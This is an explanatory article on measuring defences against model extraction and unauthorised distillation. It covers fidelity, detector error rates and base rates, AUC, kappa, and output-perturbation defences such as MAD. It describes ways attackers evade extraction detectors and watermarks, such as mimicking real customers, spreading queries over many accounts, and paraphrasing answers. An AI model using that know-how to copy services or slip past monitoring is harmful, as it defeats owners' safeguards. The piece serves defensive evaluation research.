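# How defences against model extraction are measured: fidelity loss, detection rates and AUC

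## Model extraction and the measures used to judge a defence

Model extraction, or model stealing, is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can use it but cannot look inside it. The attacker sends the model many inputs, keeps the outputs, and trains a second model to respond in the same way. The original is the victim model and the copy is the surrogate. Most victims in the research literature are services behind an API, an interface through which a customer's program sends requests and gets answers, so the attacker never obtains the victim's parameters or training data. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) counted 97 papers that introduce methods for stealing a model's behaviour in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, 47 of them aimed at image classifiers. By 2026 developers of large language models were reporting such attacks on their own services.

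Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, is also an ordinary engineering technique. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes distillation as "a widely used and legitimate training method". It becomes an attack when it is done without permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another.

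Owners object to extraction partly for commercial reasons, because the copier breaks the terms of use and gets, for a fraction of the price, what the owner paid to develop. They also object on safety grounds. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that a surrogate can acquire the victim's capabilities without its safeguards, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) puts this first among the company's concerns. The companies making this argument also stand to lose business to the copies, but the mechanism is plausible. A surrogate trained on answers to coding problems learns to code, and few of those answers would contain a refusal for it to learn from.

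### From queries to a copy

In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide an extraction into four stages. The division is useful because every defence has to act at one or more of them.

The attacker first chooses queries, up to a query budget, which is the maximum number the attack may send. Against an image classifier, the queries might be images much like the victim's training images, unrelated images or, if the attacker has no real data, synthetic images. Against a language model, the attacker can take prompts from an existing pool or generate them during the attack. QEDKS, an attack in the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, starts with three seed questions and expands them with 498 questions built from templates and 499 follow-ups to the victim's answers, for a total budget of 1,000 queries.

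Then the attacker submits the queries and collects the answers. Services differ in how much each answer reveals. Some image classifiers return only a label, such as "cat". Others return a probability for every class, so the attacker can see how close the victim model was to giving a different label. A language-model service normally returns text. This is the last step the owner can control, because the attacker can use an answer however they like once the service has returned it.

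The attacker then trains the surrogate on the pairs (q₁, r₁), …, (q_B, r_B), where B is the query budget and each r is the victim's response to the query q. The simplest method, SeqKD, trains the surrogate to reproduce the victim's text. More elaborate methods also have the surrogate write its own answer to each query, then train it to prefer the victim's.

The last stage is to evaluate the surrogate on inputs that were not used to train it. Task accuracy is how often the surrogate gives the correct answer, and fidelity is how closely its outputs match the victim's, including the victim's errors. The victim's owner can rarely evaluate the surrogate from a real attack, because it is on someone else's computers. Published fidelity figures therefore come mostly from experiments in which researchers carry out both the attack and the defence, and the attacker is only as capable as the researchers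 made it.

### What a defence tries to achieve

Some defences try to make the attacker's copy, or surrogate, worse by altering the model's answers. The owner might add noise to a classifier's probabilities, or rewrite a language model's text so that it is less useful for training, which is called anti-distillation. The natural measure is fidelity degradation, which is how far the surrogate's fidelity falls below that of a matched surrogate trained by the same procedure on unaltered answers to the same queries. Without this comparison, low fidelity might be due to a weak attack rather than the defence. Papers often report the fall in the surrogate's task accuracy as well. They should also report the utility loss, meaning any harm to legitimate users, who may receive the altered answers too.

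Other defences leave the model's answers unchanged, but inspect incoming traffic and flag what looks like extraction. Researchers judge them by their rates of correct and mistaken flags.

The remaining approach is to recognise a copy after it has been made. An owner might plant a statistical watermark in the model's answers and look for traces of it in a suspect model, or put a set of probe questions to the suspect and compare its answers with the victim's. The relevant measure is discrimination, which is how well a score separates copied models from independent ones. A common summary is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores above a randomly chosen independent model. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Researchers also use AUC to measure how well query detectors separate attack traffic from benign traffic.

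A good result on one of these measures is no evidence of a good result on another, so a claim that a defence "works" means little unless it says what the defence was meant to do. A watermark can survive training intact while the attacker still gets an excellent surrogate. When Liu and colleagues tested three watermark-type defences against three attacks, the surrogates' task accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every case, as expected, since the defences were not designed to lower it. A detector might catch every attack, but only after the attacker has collected enough answers to train on. Altered answers that ruin a surrogate may leave nothing in it that the owner could later use as proof of extraction.

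The literature has not made this easy. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, sort defences in much the same way, into attack detection, ownership verification and attack prevention, with a further group for combinations. The measures they list for defences include:

- defence success rate, the share of attacks that fail to reach a preset level of accuracy or fidelity;
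- the trade-off between utility and security;
- query detectability, usually in the form of precision, recall and the F1 score;
- robustness to adaptive attacks.

For attacks, they add extraction accuracy, fidelity, efficiency (how much accuracy the attacker gets per query), transferability to related tasks, and how closely the recovered parameters match the originals.

Several of these measures are less reliable than they sound. Defence success rate depends on the fidelity threshold the researcher chooses. For example, a defence that holds surrogates to 79% fidelity always succeeds if the threshold is 80% and never does if it is 75%. The survey's definitions of extraction accuracy and fidelity also nearly coincide, since both concern agreement with the victim's predictions. Oliynyk and colleagues instead reserve accuracy for performance on the victim's original task, so the word can mean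 different things in different papers. They also found no metric that appeared in all 47 papers on image classifiers, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks a standard way of evaluating attacks or defences.

### How often a detector is wrong

Two rates describe a query detector's performance. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attack cases the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases it flags. The survey's "recall" is another name for TPR.

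The person handling the alarms wants to know how likely a flagged case is to be an attack, which neither rate measures. This likelihood is the precision, the share of flagged cases that are attacks. It depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are attacks, which is not a property of the detector.

Suppose a service divides its traffic into windows, short runs of consecutive queries, and 1,000 out of 1,000,000 windows come from attackers. These figures are invented, but a large service with mostly honest customers would face a similar imbalance. The detector has a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%.

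| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack windows | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Benign windows | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All windows | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

The detector catches 990 of the 1,000 attack windows and raises 9,990 false alarms. Precision is 990 / 10,980, or about 9%. Ten out of every eleven alarms concern an innocent customer, and this from a detector that most papers would be pleased to report. In general,

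precision = (TPR × base rate) / (TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate)).

When attacks are rare, precision depends almost entirely on the FPR. Raising the TPR in the example from 99% to 100% leaves precision at about 9%. Cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.01% reduces the false alarms to about 100 and raises precision to about 91%. Measuring an FPR that low requires a lot of benign traffic, but experiments often have little.

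In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the decision unit (what the detector judges) is a batch of 50 queries. They set each detector's threshold on 16 benign batches, then tested it on 20 attack batches and four held-out benign ones. With four benign batches, the FPR can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. A detector that wrongly flags half of all benign batches would still make no mistakes on four of them one time in sixteen, so an FPR of 0% on this test is very weak evidence that the detector's true FPR is low.

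The same set-up shows why precision measured in an experiment does not carry over to a real service. Attacks made up 20 of the 24 test batches, a base rate of 83%, and nearly any detector that flags attacks at all would look precise on that mixture. The F1 score has the same problem because it averages precision and recall. The detector in the table would score 0.99 on a test set with equal numbers of attack and benign windows, but it scores about 0.17 on the traffic in the table. TPR and FPR are the better numbers to report because they do not change with the proportion of attacks, provided the attacks and customers are of the same sort as in the test.

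A detection rate also needs a stated decision unit, because rates for different units are not comparable. A detector can classify one query, a window of queries, a whole account or, when a copy is suspected, a trained model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that any customer might send, asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning in full. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive through hundreds of coordinated accounts, a pattern that a detector classifying queries one at a time cannot detect.

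A detector's FPR can change drastically with the unit it is measured over. If a detector has a 1% FPR per window and its errors are independent, an honest customer who generates 100 windows of traffic has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of triggering at least one false alarm. A company that suspended accounts on a single flag would suspend most of its heavy users. In practice the errors will not be independent, and will probably cluster on customers whose honest work resembles extraction. There are many such customers, as the Frontier Model Forum points out that every querying method it describes also has benign uses, such as asking a model to grade answers and explain the grades.

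### Attackers who change their methods

Even a carefully measured TPR applies only to the attack it was measured on. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, two detectors, MMD and SEAT, flagged 100% of the batches from QEDKS, which builds its questions from templates and follow-ups. Against SeqKD, which took its queries from a fixed pool, MMD flagged none and SEAT flagged one batch out of 20 (5%). The pool explains much of this difference, because four-fifths of it consists of prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. Most of the attack queries, taken individually, were therefore ordinary ones.

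SeqKD is a plain training method from 2016 that happened to use natural-looking queries, so any evasion was unintentional. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. Against a detector, the attacker might copy the style of real customers, spread the queries over many accounts or, as Anthropic reports of one proxy network, mix them with unrelated requests. Against noisy outputs, the attacker might ask the same question several times and average the answers, a weakness that Zhao and colleagues note in defences of that type. Against a watermark, the attacker usually rewrites the answers before training on them.

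How much an adaptive test proves depends on what the researchers let the attacker know and do. The adaptive attackers in the benchmark either paraphrase the victim's answers with a separate model or translate them from English into French and back. They know neither the owner's secret keys nor the detector's threshold, and they get no feedback on whether the rewriting worked. Because these attackers are fairly weak, failing against them is a serious problem for a defence, but surviving them is only limited evidence that it works. Liu and colleagues leave stronger attackers to future work.

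The researchers train a new surrogate on the rewritten text and measure the surrogate, whereas many tests only check whether the watermark is still in the text. This matters because rewriting can remove a watermark but also make the text less useful for training, in which case the attacker gains little. Here, both paraphrase and translation lowered the surrogate's fidelity under all three watermark-type defences, and translation lowered it more.

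## How closely a surrogate matches the victim: accuracy and fidelity

A surrogate can do the victim's job well without being a faithful copy of it, because a faithful copy also repeats the victim's mistakes. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, built a classification of extraction attacks on this distinction, and later papers still use it. They describe three goals, here from hardest to easiest:

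- functional equivalence, where the surrogate gives the same output as the victim on every possible input;
- fidelity, where the surrogate matches the victim as often as possible on inputs from a stated distribution;
- task accuracy, where only correct answers count.

They set aside the still harder goal of recovering the victim's exact parameters, because queries alone cannot determine them. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Doubling the weights and bias going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves all the network's outputs the same.

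### Thieves and scouts

Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’*, illustrate accuracy and fidelity with a victim model that separates crosses from dots with a straight line and gets four points wrong. A slightly tilted line that gets the same four points wrong has perfect fidelity on these points, while a line that gets all four right has perfect accuracy but lower fidelity.

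An attacker who wants to stop paying for the service, or to sell a rival one, cares about accuracy rather than fidelity, because they have no use for the victim's mistakes. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) takes the natural test of success for such an attack to be whether stealing the model costs less than building it. The paper puts the cost of labelling CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs, at about $2,400. An attack that uses 20 million synthetic queries would therefore save money only if each answer cost less than $0.00012, while an attacker with 3,000 suitable photographs could pay up to $0.80 per answer.

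An attacker preparing a further attack prefers a surrogate that closely matches the victim's behaviour. For example, the attacker can use the surrogate to search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them, and then send them to the victim. The surrogate's parameters are visible and attempts on it are free, and the more closely it matches the victim, the better the attack works. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the victim's training data. A surrogate is more useful for this if it reproduces the victim's confidence as well as its labels.

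### What a fidelity figure can hide

For a victim f, a surrogate f̂ and a distribution D of inputs, fidelity is the expected agreement

F = E[S(f̂(x), f(x))], with x drawn from D,

where S scores the similarity of two outputs from 0 to 1. Jagielski and colleagues use the simplest score, which is 1 if both models rank the same class highest and 0 otherwise. Fidelity is then the probability that the two models give the same label, and researchers estimate it by counting agreements on a sample.

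The two models' accuracies already confine this number to a range. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates on D. Whenever the models give different labels, at least one of them is wrong, and that can happen on at most e₁ + e₂ of the inputs. Whenever one model is right and the other wrong, they disagree, and that must happen on at least |e₁ − e₂| of the inputs, because the better model does not make enough errors to cover all of the worse model's. Therefore

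1 − (e₁ + e₂) ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |e₁ − e₂|,

with a floor of zero if the errors sum to more than one.

Two models that are each 90% accurate on the same 1,000 inputs get 100 wrong each. If they fail on different inputs, they disagree on 200 and agree on 80%. If they fail on the same 100 inputs and give the same wrong labels, they agree on 100%. If their errors are unrelated, they would agree on 81% to 82%. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough to tell whether the second model is a copy of the first or just another competent model.

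The range is informative when applied to real results. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues trained a victim on CIFAR-10 to 95.75% accuracy. Their attacker had the victim's training images without the labels, and queried the victim for labels on 250, 1,000 or 4,000 of them. Plain training used only the labelled images, while the MixMatch method also used the unlabelled ones. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

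| Queries | Training | Accuracy | Fidelity | Possible range of fidelity | Victim's errors copied, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Plain | 53.35% | 53.61% | 49.1–57.6% | 53% |
| 1,000 | Plain | 73.47% | 73.96% | 69.2–77.7% | 56% |
| 4,000 | Plain | 86.51% | 87.37% | 82.3–90.8% | 60% |
| 250 | MixMatch | 87.98% | 88.79% | 83.7–92.2% | 60% |
| 1,000 | MixMatch | 90.63% | 91.39% | 86.4–94.9% | 59% |
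| 4,000 | MixMatch | 93.29% | 93.99% | 89.0–97.5% | 58% |

The final column gives the most errors that the surrogate can have copied from the victim, which is half the distance between the measured fidelity and the bottom of the range. The distance is halved because each error the surrogate repeats exactly removes two possible disagreements, so agreement rises by two inputs.

Fidelity rises from 54% to 94% down the table, almost entirely because the surrogates get better at recognising photographs. The maximum share of the victim's errors that each surrogate could have copied hardly changes. Even the surrogate with 94% fidelity failed to copy at least two-fifths of them.

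A defence that makes the surrogate much less accurate than the victim also lowers the maximum possible fidelity, so a large drop in fidelity may show only that the surrogate has become bad at the task. Readers can check this only if a paper reports both accuracy and fidelity.

A fidelity figure also needs a baseline from a model that never queried the victim. Jagielski and colleagues provide one in their largest experiment. The victim was an image classifier that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and the attacker had the 1.3 million training images of ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes. The attacker queried the victim on all of these images, and the best resulting surrogate had a fidelity of 96.24% on a lenient measure that considers a model's five most likely labels. The same architecture trained on ImageNet's public labels, without any queries, scored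 95.11%. Querying the victim therefore raised fidelity by about one percentage point. Shafran and colleagues later reached the similar conclusion that attackers who already have data like the victim's mostly use the victim as a labelling service.

### Why retraining stops short of a perfect copy

Jagielski and colleagues tested how closely retraining can match a victim model when the attacker has everything the victim's owner had. They repeated the same training procedure ten times on the same data from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The resulting models were about 90% accurate and agreed on 93.4% of test images. Fixing the starting weights and the order of the data raised agreement only to 93.7%, because small variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic still changed the outcome of training.

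In that setting, a defence should be measured against 93% fidelity, because an undefended attacker could do no better by retraining. A defence that holds a surrogate to 90% has therefore reduced fidelity by about three points, although measuring from 100% would give ten.

Jagielski and colleagues got past this limit by calculating the victim's weights directly. Their method applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Along any straight line through the input space, the output of such a network is a series of straight segments, and each bend between segments is where one unit switches on or off. The attacker finds the bends, compares the slopes on either side to work out the weights going into each unit, and solves for the last layer algebraically.

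For handwritten-digit classifiers with up to 50,000 parameters, the recovered networks matched the victim on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 parameters, they matched on 99.98%. The attacks took about 150,000 to 1.2 million queries and needed the victim's raw scores to 64-bit precision. Returning only labels, or adding noise to the outputs, defeats the method. Its inventors extended it to deeper networks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020).

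Agreement on all 10,000 digits does not prove that a surrogate is functionally equivalent to the victim. The two could still disagree on about 0.03% of such digits, and other kinds of input remain untested. Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking two neural networks for functional equivalence is NP-hard in general, even for someone who has the weights of both. Their better evidence of equivalence is that the recovered first-layer weights matched the victim's to an average of 23 bits.

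### The choice of inputs

The Fashion-MNIST models that agreed on 93.4% of test images agreed on only 67.1% of adversarial examples and 60.2% of images made of random pixels. All three percentages are measures of fidelity.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, had already dealt with this by reporting two errors. Their test error is the share of a held-out test set on which surrogate and victim disagree:

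R_test = (1/|T|) Σ d(f(x), f̂(x)), summed over the test set T,

where d is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they do not. Their uniform error, R_unif, is the same average over inputs drawn evenly from the whole space of possible feature values, and they found 10,000 such inputs enough for a stable estimate. Fidelity on either set is one minus the error.

A surrogate's fidelity can be lower on either test inputs or uniformly distributed ones. Tramèr and colleagues attacked decision trees, which sort an input through a series of questions until it reaches a "leaf" holding the answer. The attack told leaves apart by the label and confidence score returned. One tree, built from a survey about steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct responses, so the attack confused leaves and missed parts of the tree. The surrogate matched the victim on 92.45% of test inputs and 86.40% of uniform ones. For a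 spam filter, the figures were 87.20% and 100.00%, probably because real emails cluster in small regions of the tree that uniform inputs almost never reach.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit a model's explanations of its decisions, warn that a surrogate can have high fidelity on natural test data and still miss whole branches of a decision tree. In an invented example, one branch of a lending model handles one applicant in a thousand, and the surrogate gets every applicant in that branch wrong. A test set of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of containing nobody from the branch, in which case the errors would not lower the measured fidelity at all. Even on a very large test set, they would lower it by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

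For trees, a surrogate's fidelity can be proved without sampling. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, attack services that return counterfactual explanations, meaning the nearest input that would have received a different decision. Their algorithm requests a counterfactual inside a region of the input space. If one exists, it reveals a boundary, and the algorithm splits the region there. If none exists, every input in the region must have the same label. Once the algorithm has found the label for every region, the surrogate is provably identical to the victim, a guarantee that a test set cannot provide. The proof covers trees and combinations of trees, and it depends on the service returning the truly nearest counterfactual.

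The inputs used to measure fidelity should depend on the claim being tested. A claim about theft calls for the inputs that paying customers send, and a claim about reconnaissance calls for the altered inputs that the attacker plans to use. Uniformly random inputs are a sensible check on a decision tree with a dozen features, but for an image classifier they are visual noise, and a thief doesn't need the surrogate to match the victim on noise.

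### Probabilities and lucky agreement

Label agreement discards information when a service returns probabilities. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call the probabilities or scores soft predictions and the resulting labels hard predictions. If a victim gives "cat" 55% and "dog" 45%, and the surrogate gives them 95% and 5%, the labels agree although the surrogate is far more confident. Labels can also differ when the probabilities are almost identical, as when the victim gives 51% and 49% and the surrogate gives 49% and 51%.

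Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0.40 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Tramèr and colleagues used it beside label agreement, and for simple two-class models that they extracted with an average of 41 queries it was below one in a billion. Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

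where p is the victim's distribution and q the surrogate's. With natural logarithms it is about 0.69 in the first case and 0.0008 in the second. It punishes confident mistakes severely, and becomes infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to a class that the victim considers possible. It also changes if p and q swap places, so a paper has to state the direction. Language-model services that return only text allow neither measure, and researchers compare the wording or meaning of the answers instead.

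Agreement can also be high by luck when one class dominates. Imagine a fraud detector that passes 95% of payments. A surrogate that passes every payment has learned nothing about fraud, yet its fidelity is 95%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each model kept its own label frequencies but assigned the labels independently. For the useless surrogate p_e is also 95%, so κ is 0. A surrogate that blocks 5% of payments and agrees with the victim on 97% of them has a p_e of 90.5% and a κ of about 0.68.

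Kappa calculated on labels can still be high just because both models are accurate. With ten equally common classes, two 90%-accurate models with unrelated errors would score about 0.79. To see whether models fail on the same inputs, researchers can instead calculate kappa on whether each answer was right or wrong, as *HumanVQA* (2026) does in comparing AI models with people. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) applies this version to circuits, parts of a neural network that researchers isolate to explain its behaviour. As the circuits grew, their agreement on right and wrong answers rose with their accuracy, from 52% to 92%. But kappa never exceeded 0.047, so the circuits failed on the same examples little more often than chance would predict.

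By the same calculation, the retrained Fashion-MNIST models have a kappa of at least 0.63. They had the same training data and procedure, and some pictures of clothing are hard for any classifier. A kappa above zero is therefore weak evidence of copying unless independently trained models score clearly lower.

### What papers report, and fidelity against queries

Few papers on image classifiers report enough information for these checks. Oliynyk and colleagues found that accuracy is the measure researchers report most often, and that many leave out fidelity. A surrogate's accuracy means little unless the paper also gives the victim's. For example, a surrogate with 85% accuracy nearly matches a victim with 86% but falls well short of one with 99%.

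Some papers report transferability, the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that also fool the victim. In the 12 papers whose settings Oliynyk and colleagues compared, the largest alteration allowed ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. Larger alterations fool the victim more easily, so the papers' transferability scores are not comparable.

Results are also hard to compare because papers differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 papers into 24 scenarios by the attacker's data, the outputs available and whether the attacker knows the victim's architecture. No scenario contained more than 11 papers, and a quarter contained none. Only seven papers stated whether the victim had started from pre-trained weights, and 18 did so for the surrogate. A surrogate that starts from a good public model may agree with the victim on most inputs before the attack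 begins.

They recommend reporting the surrogate's accuracy and fidelity together with the victim's accuracy, all measured on the dataset's full standard test set. They also ask for a full description of what the attacker knows and for the number of queries, including any used to check the surrogate during training. They distinguish this number from the query budget, because an attack with a budget of 50,000 queries may have stopped improving after 10,000.

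For attacks that train a surrogate, Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing how many queries different attacks need to reach the same fidelity. In the CIFAR-10 table, MixMatch reaches 88.79% with 250 queries, while plain training reaches 87.37% with 4,000. Testing both only at 4,000 queries would show a gap of less than seven points, but not that MixMatch needs at most one-sixteenth as many queries to reach 87.37%.

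The effect of extra queries on fidelity can depend on which inputs are used to measure it. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, using several query budgets. With 1,112 queries, fidelity was 98.17% on test inputs and 94.32% on uniformly sampled inputs, but with 11,125 queries both were above 99.9%. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) attacks a credit model, and in one set-up, going from 100 to 200 queries raised test fidelity from 80% to 82% but lowered uniform fidelity from 89% to 78%.

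Researchers need two such curves to judge a defence, one with it and one without. The vertical gap at a given number of queries is the fidelity degradation, and the horizontal gap is the number of extra queries the attacker must buy to make up for it. A defence that lowers the surrogate's fidelity by ten points at 1,000 queries may not lower it at all at 4,000, in which case it has quadrupled the number of queries the attacker must buy without preventing the copy. If the defended curve levels off well below the undefended one, more queries of the same kind will not help, and the attacker has to find a different attack. Fidelity measured at a single query budget cannot distinguish these outcomes, and the difference matters most where extra queries can average out a defence's noise.

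## Altered outputs from image classifiers: damage to the surrogate and cost to users

Probabilities give an attacker more to train on than labels alone, so the simplest defences for an image classifier return less detail. The owner can round the probabilities or report only the highest few. *ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) tested both measures against an attacker with no photographs. The attack starts from random noise, trains a surrogate on the victim's answers, and then uses the surrogate to generate better images for the next round of queries.

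In one test, the service rounded its probabilities to two decimals. In the other, it returned only the highest probability, and the attacker split the remaining probability evenly among the other classes.

| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate, no defence | Surrogate, rounding | Surrogate, top probability only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.94% | 93.19% | 92.58% | 88.76% |
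| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 91.93% | 80.79% | 80.31% | 69.64% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.10% | 92.03% | 96.69% | 95.43% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 95.67% | 90.37% | 90.03% | 91.11% |

On MNIST, both defences improved the surrogate. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty added by rounding sometimes helps training. But an attacker can round the answers themselves, so 92.03% was not the best this attacker could have done. If a surrogate can gain almost five points by losing information, then falls of half a point under rounding are not meaningful, and even the fall of 4.4 points on SVHN needs repeated runs to confirm it.

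The 11-point fall on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack. It occurred under the synthetic attack, which needed about 750 million queries. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with Knockoff Nets, which queries the victim with ordinary photographs from another collection. With 50,000 queries, their surrogate lost only 0.2 points when the service returned labels alone. An owner who tested truncation only against the synthetic attack would overestimate its protection against an attack that needs far fewer queries.

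### Pushing the surrogate's training off course

*Prediction Poisoning* also introduced a more aggressive defence, MAD (maximising angular deviation), which returns false probabilities chosen to disrupt the surrogate's training. A neural network learns by gradient descent. After each batch of examples, the training program calculates the direction in which to change the network's parameters to bring its outputs closer to the given answers. MAD looks for probabilities that turn this direction as far as possible from the one the true probabilities would produce.

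Let y be the victim's true probabilities for K classes and ỹ the altered ones. Let G be a matrix with one row per class, each row holding the gradient of that class's log-probability with respect to the surrogate's parameters. Training on y moves the parameters along Gᵀy, and training on ỹ moves them along Gᵀỹ. The defence solves

maximise ‖ Gᵀỹ/‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy/‖Gᵀy‖ ‖², subject to ‖y − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ε,

where ỹ must also be a valid set of probabilities. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the directions, so the objective equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The constraint limits the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between true and altered probabilities. It runs from 0 to 2, and the limit ε is the owner's only setting.

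The owner cannot calculate G for the attacker's model, so the defence uses a stand-in network. Random, untrained weights worked better than trained ones. For each query, the service then

1. calculates the true probabilities y;
2. calculates G on the stand-in network;
3. tries each of the K answers that put all the probability on one class, and keeps the one, y*, that turns the gradient furthest;
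4. returns the mixture ỹ = (1 − α)y + αy*, with α as large as ε allows.

Suppose the true answer is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and y* puts all the probability on the third class. The L1 distance between them is 1.8. With ε = 0.5, α is about 0.28 and the service returns about (0.51, 0.14, 0.35), which keeps the right label. With ε = 0.9, α is 0.5 and the service returns (0.35, 0.10, 0.55), which changes the label to the third class.

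A completely confident answer, (1, 0, 0), keeps its label until ε exceeds 1. This probably explains much of the defence's success. A classifier is usually confident about images like its training data, and the experiments assume customers send such images. It is less confident about an attacker's unrelated images, as Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) showed in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*. A limit just below 1 therefore changes many of the attacker's labels but few of the customers'. On CIFAR-10, the limits that Orekondy and colleagues considered reasonable were 0.95 to 0.99.

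The tests covered six victim models and four attacks, each with 50,000 queries. On MNIST, the defence cut the accuracy of the surrogate trained by Knockoff Nets, the strongest attack, from 99.1% to 69.8%, and that of a weaker attack's surrogate from 87.3% to 35.7%, while the victim lost less than one point. On CUB200, which contains photographs of 200 bird species, the Knockoff surrogate fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the victim lost two points. Random noise strong enough to hold a surrogate below 70% reduced the victim's accuracy far more.

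The altered answers slow training more than they reverse it. With a limit of 1 on CIFAR-10, the average gradient turned by only about 25°, even when the defence had the attacker's actual parameters instead of a stand-in. Orekondy and colleagues estimate that the attacker's queries become 10 to 100 times less efficient.

The paper's abstract reports an increase in the attacker's error rate of up to 85 times. This ratio mostly reflects how small the error was to begin with. In the two Knockoff results above, the error rises from 0.9% to 30.2% on digits, a factor of 34, and from 34.9% to 58.1% on birds, a factor of 1.7. Yet the surrogates lost similar amounts of accuracy, 29 and 23 points.

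These figures are all for task accuracy, since the paper does not measure fidelity. The difference is small on MNIST, where the victim is so accurate that a surrogate with 69.8% accuracy must agree with the victim's original labels on 69.2% to 70.4% of test images. On CUB200, agreement could be anywhere from 22% to 62% by the same calculation.

### Plotting damage against cost

Any defence with adjustable strength can look effective if the owner accepts a much less useful service. Orekondy and colleagues therefore tested theirs at several limits on how much the outputs could be altered, and plotted the surrogate's accuracy against the victim's. The curve starts at the two models' accuracies without the defence. A perfect defence would reach the corner of the plot where the victim keeps its full accuracy and the surrogate's is no better than chance.

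A single point on the curve can make a defence look better or worse than it is. Kariyappa and Qureshi report that their defence, adaptive misinformation, reduces accuracy for users by less than 0.5%. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) tested it on CIFAR-10 at three strengths, and the victim's accuracy fell from 91.56% to 91.23%, 89.10% and 85.14%. Only the mildest setting kept the loss below 0.5%, so that figure should not be paired with a surrogate accuracy measured at the strongest setting.

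Two defences should be compared at the same loss of victim accuracy. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's comparison on Flowers-17, a small set of flower photographs, the victim was about 91% accurate under either defence. The surrogate reached 14.3% accuracy under their defence and 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning. Comparing defences at a single level of loss may not be enough, because their ranking can change at another level. For example, defence A might limit a surrogate to 70% accuracy when the victim loses one point and 60% when it loses five, while defence B limits it to 80% and 30%. An owner who will accept only a one-point loss should choose A, and one who will accept five should choose B.

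The curve also depends on how harm to users is measured. Accuracy does not measure damage to the probabilities, and Orekondy and colleagues also plot the L1 distance between the original and altered probabilities. On MNIST, reducing the surrogate's accuracy below 80% took an L1 distance of 0.95, which means moving almost half the probability to the wrong classes. A customer who only reads the label may notice nothing, but one who sends doubtful cases to a human checker can no longer tell which cases are doubtful.

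MAD also makes users wait longer for predictions, because it repeats part of its calculation for every class. On Caltech256, which has 256 classes, the average time per prediction rose from 5 to 816 milliseconds.

### What the top label gives away

An owner can alter a model's probabilities without reducing its accuracy by keeping the top class the same. Orekondy and colleagues tested two defences that do this, a constrained version of MAD and the older reverse sigmoid. Both cut the accuracy of Knockoff surrogates by at least 20 points on every dataset, apparently without affecting customers who want only the label.

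The attacker can respond by ignoring the probabilities and training on the top labels alone, which recovered up to 100% of the surrogate's undefended accuracy. Altering the probabilities cannot prevent this if the top label is preserved, because the attacker still gets everything a label-only service would provide. Against a competent attacker, such a defence can therefore reduce the surrogate's accuracy by at most the difference between training on true probabilities and training on labels.

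Returning only labels instead of probabilities lowered the accuracy of the Knockoff Nets surrogate by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by as much as 23.4 points on CUB200. CUB200 has 200 bird species, and the probabilities also show which ones look alike, which a label does not. Unconstrained MAD did almost exactly the same damage on CUB200, but lowered the defended model's accuracy by two points. An owner whose customers don't need probabilities could apparently get the same protection by returning only labels.

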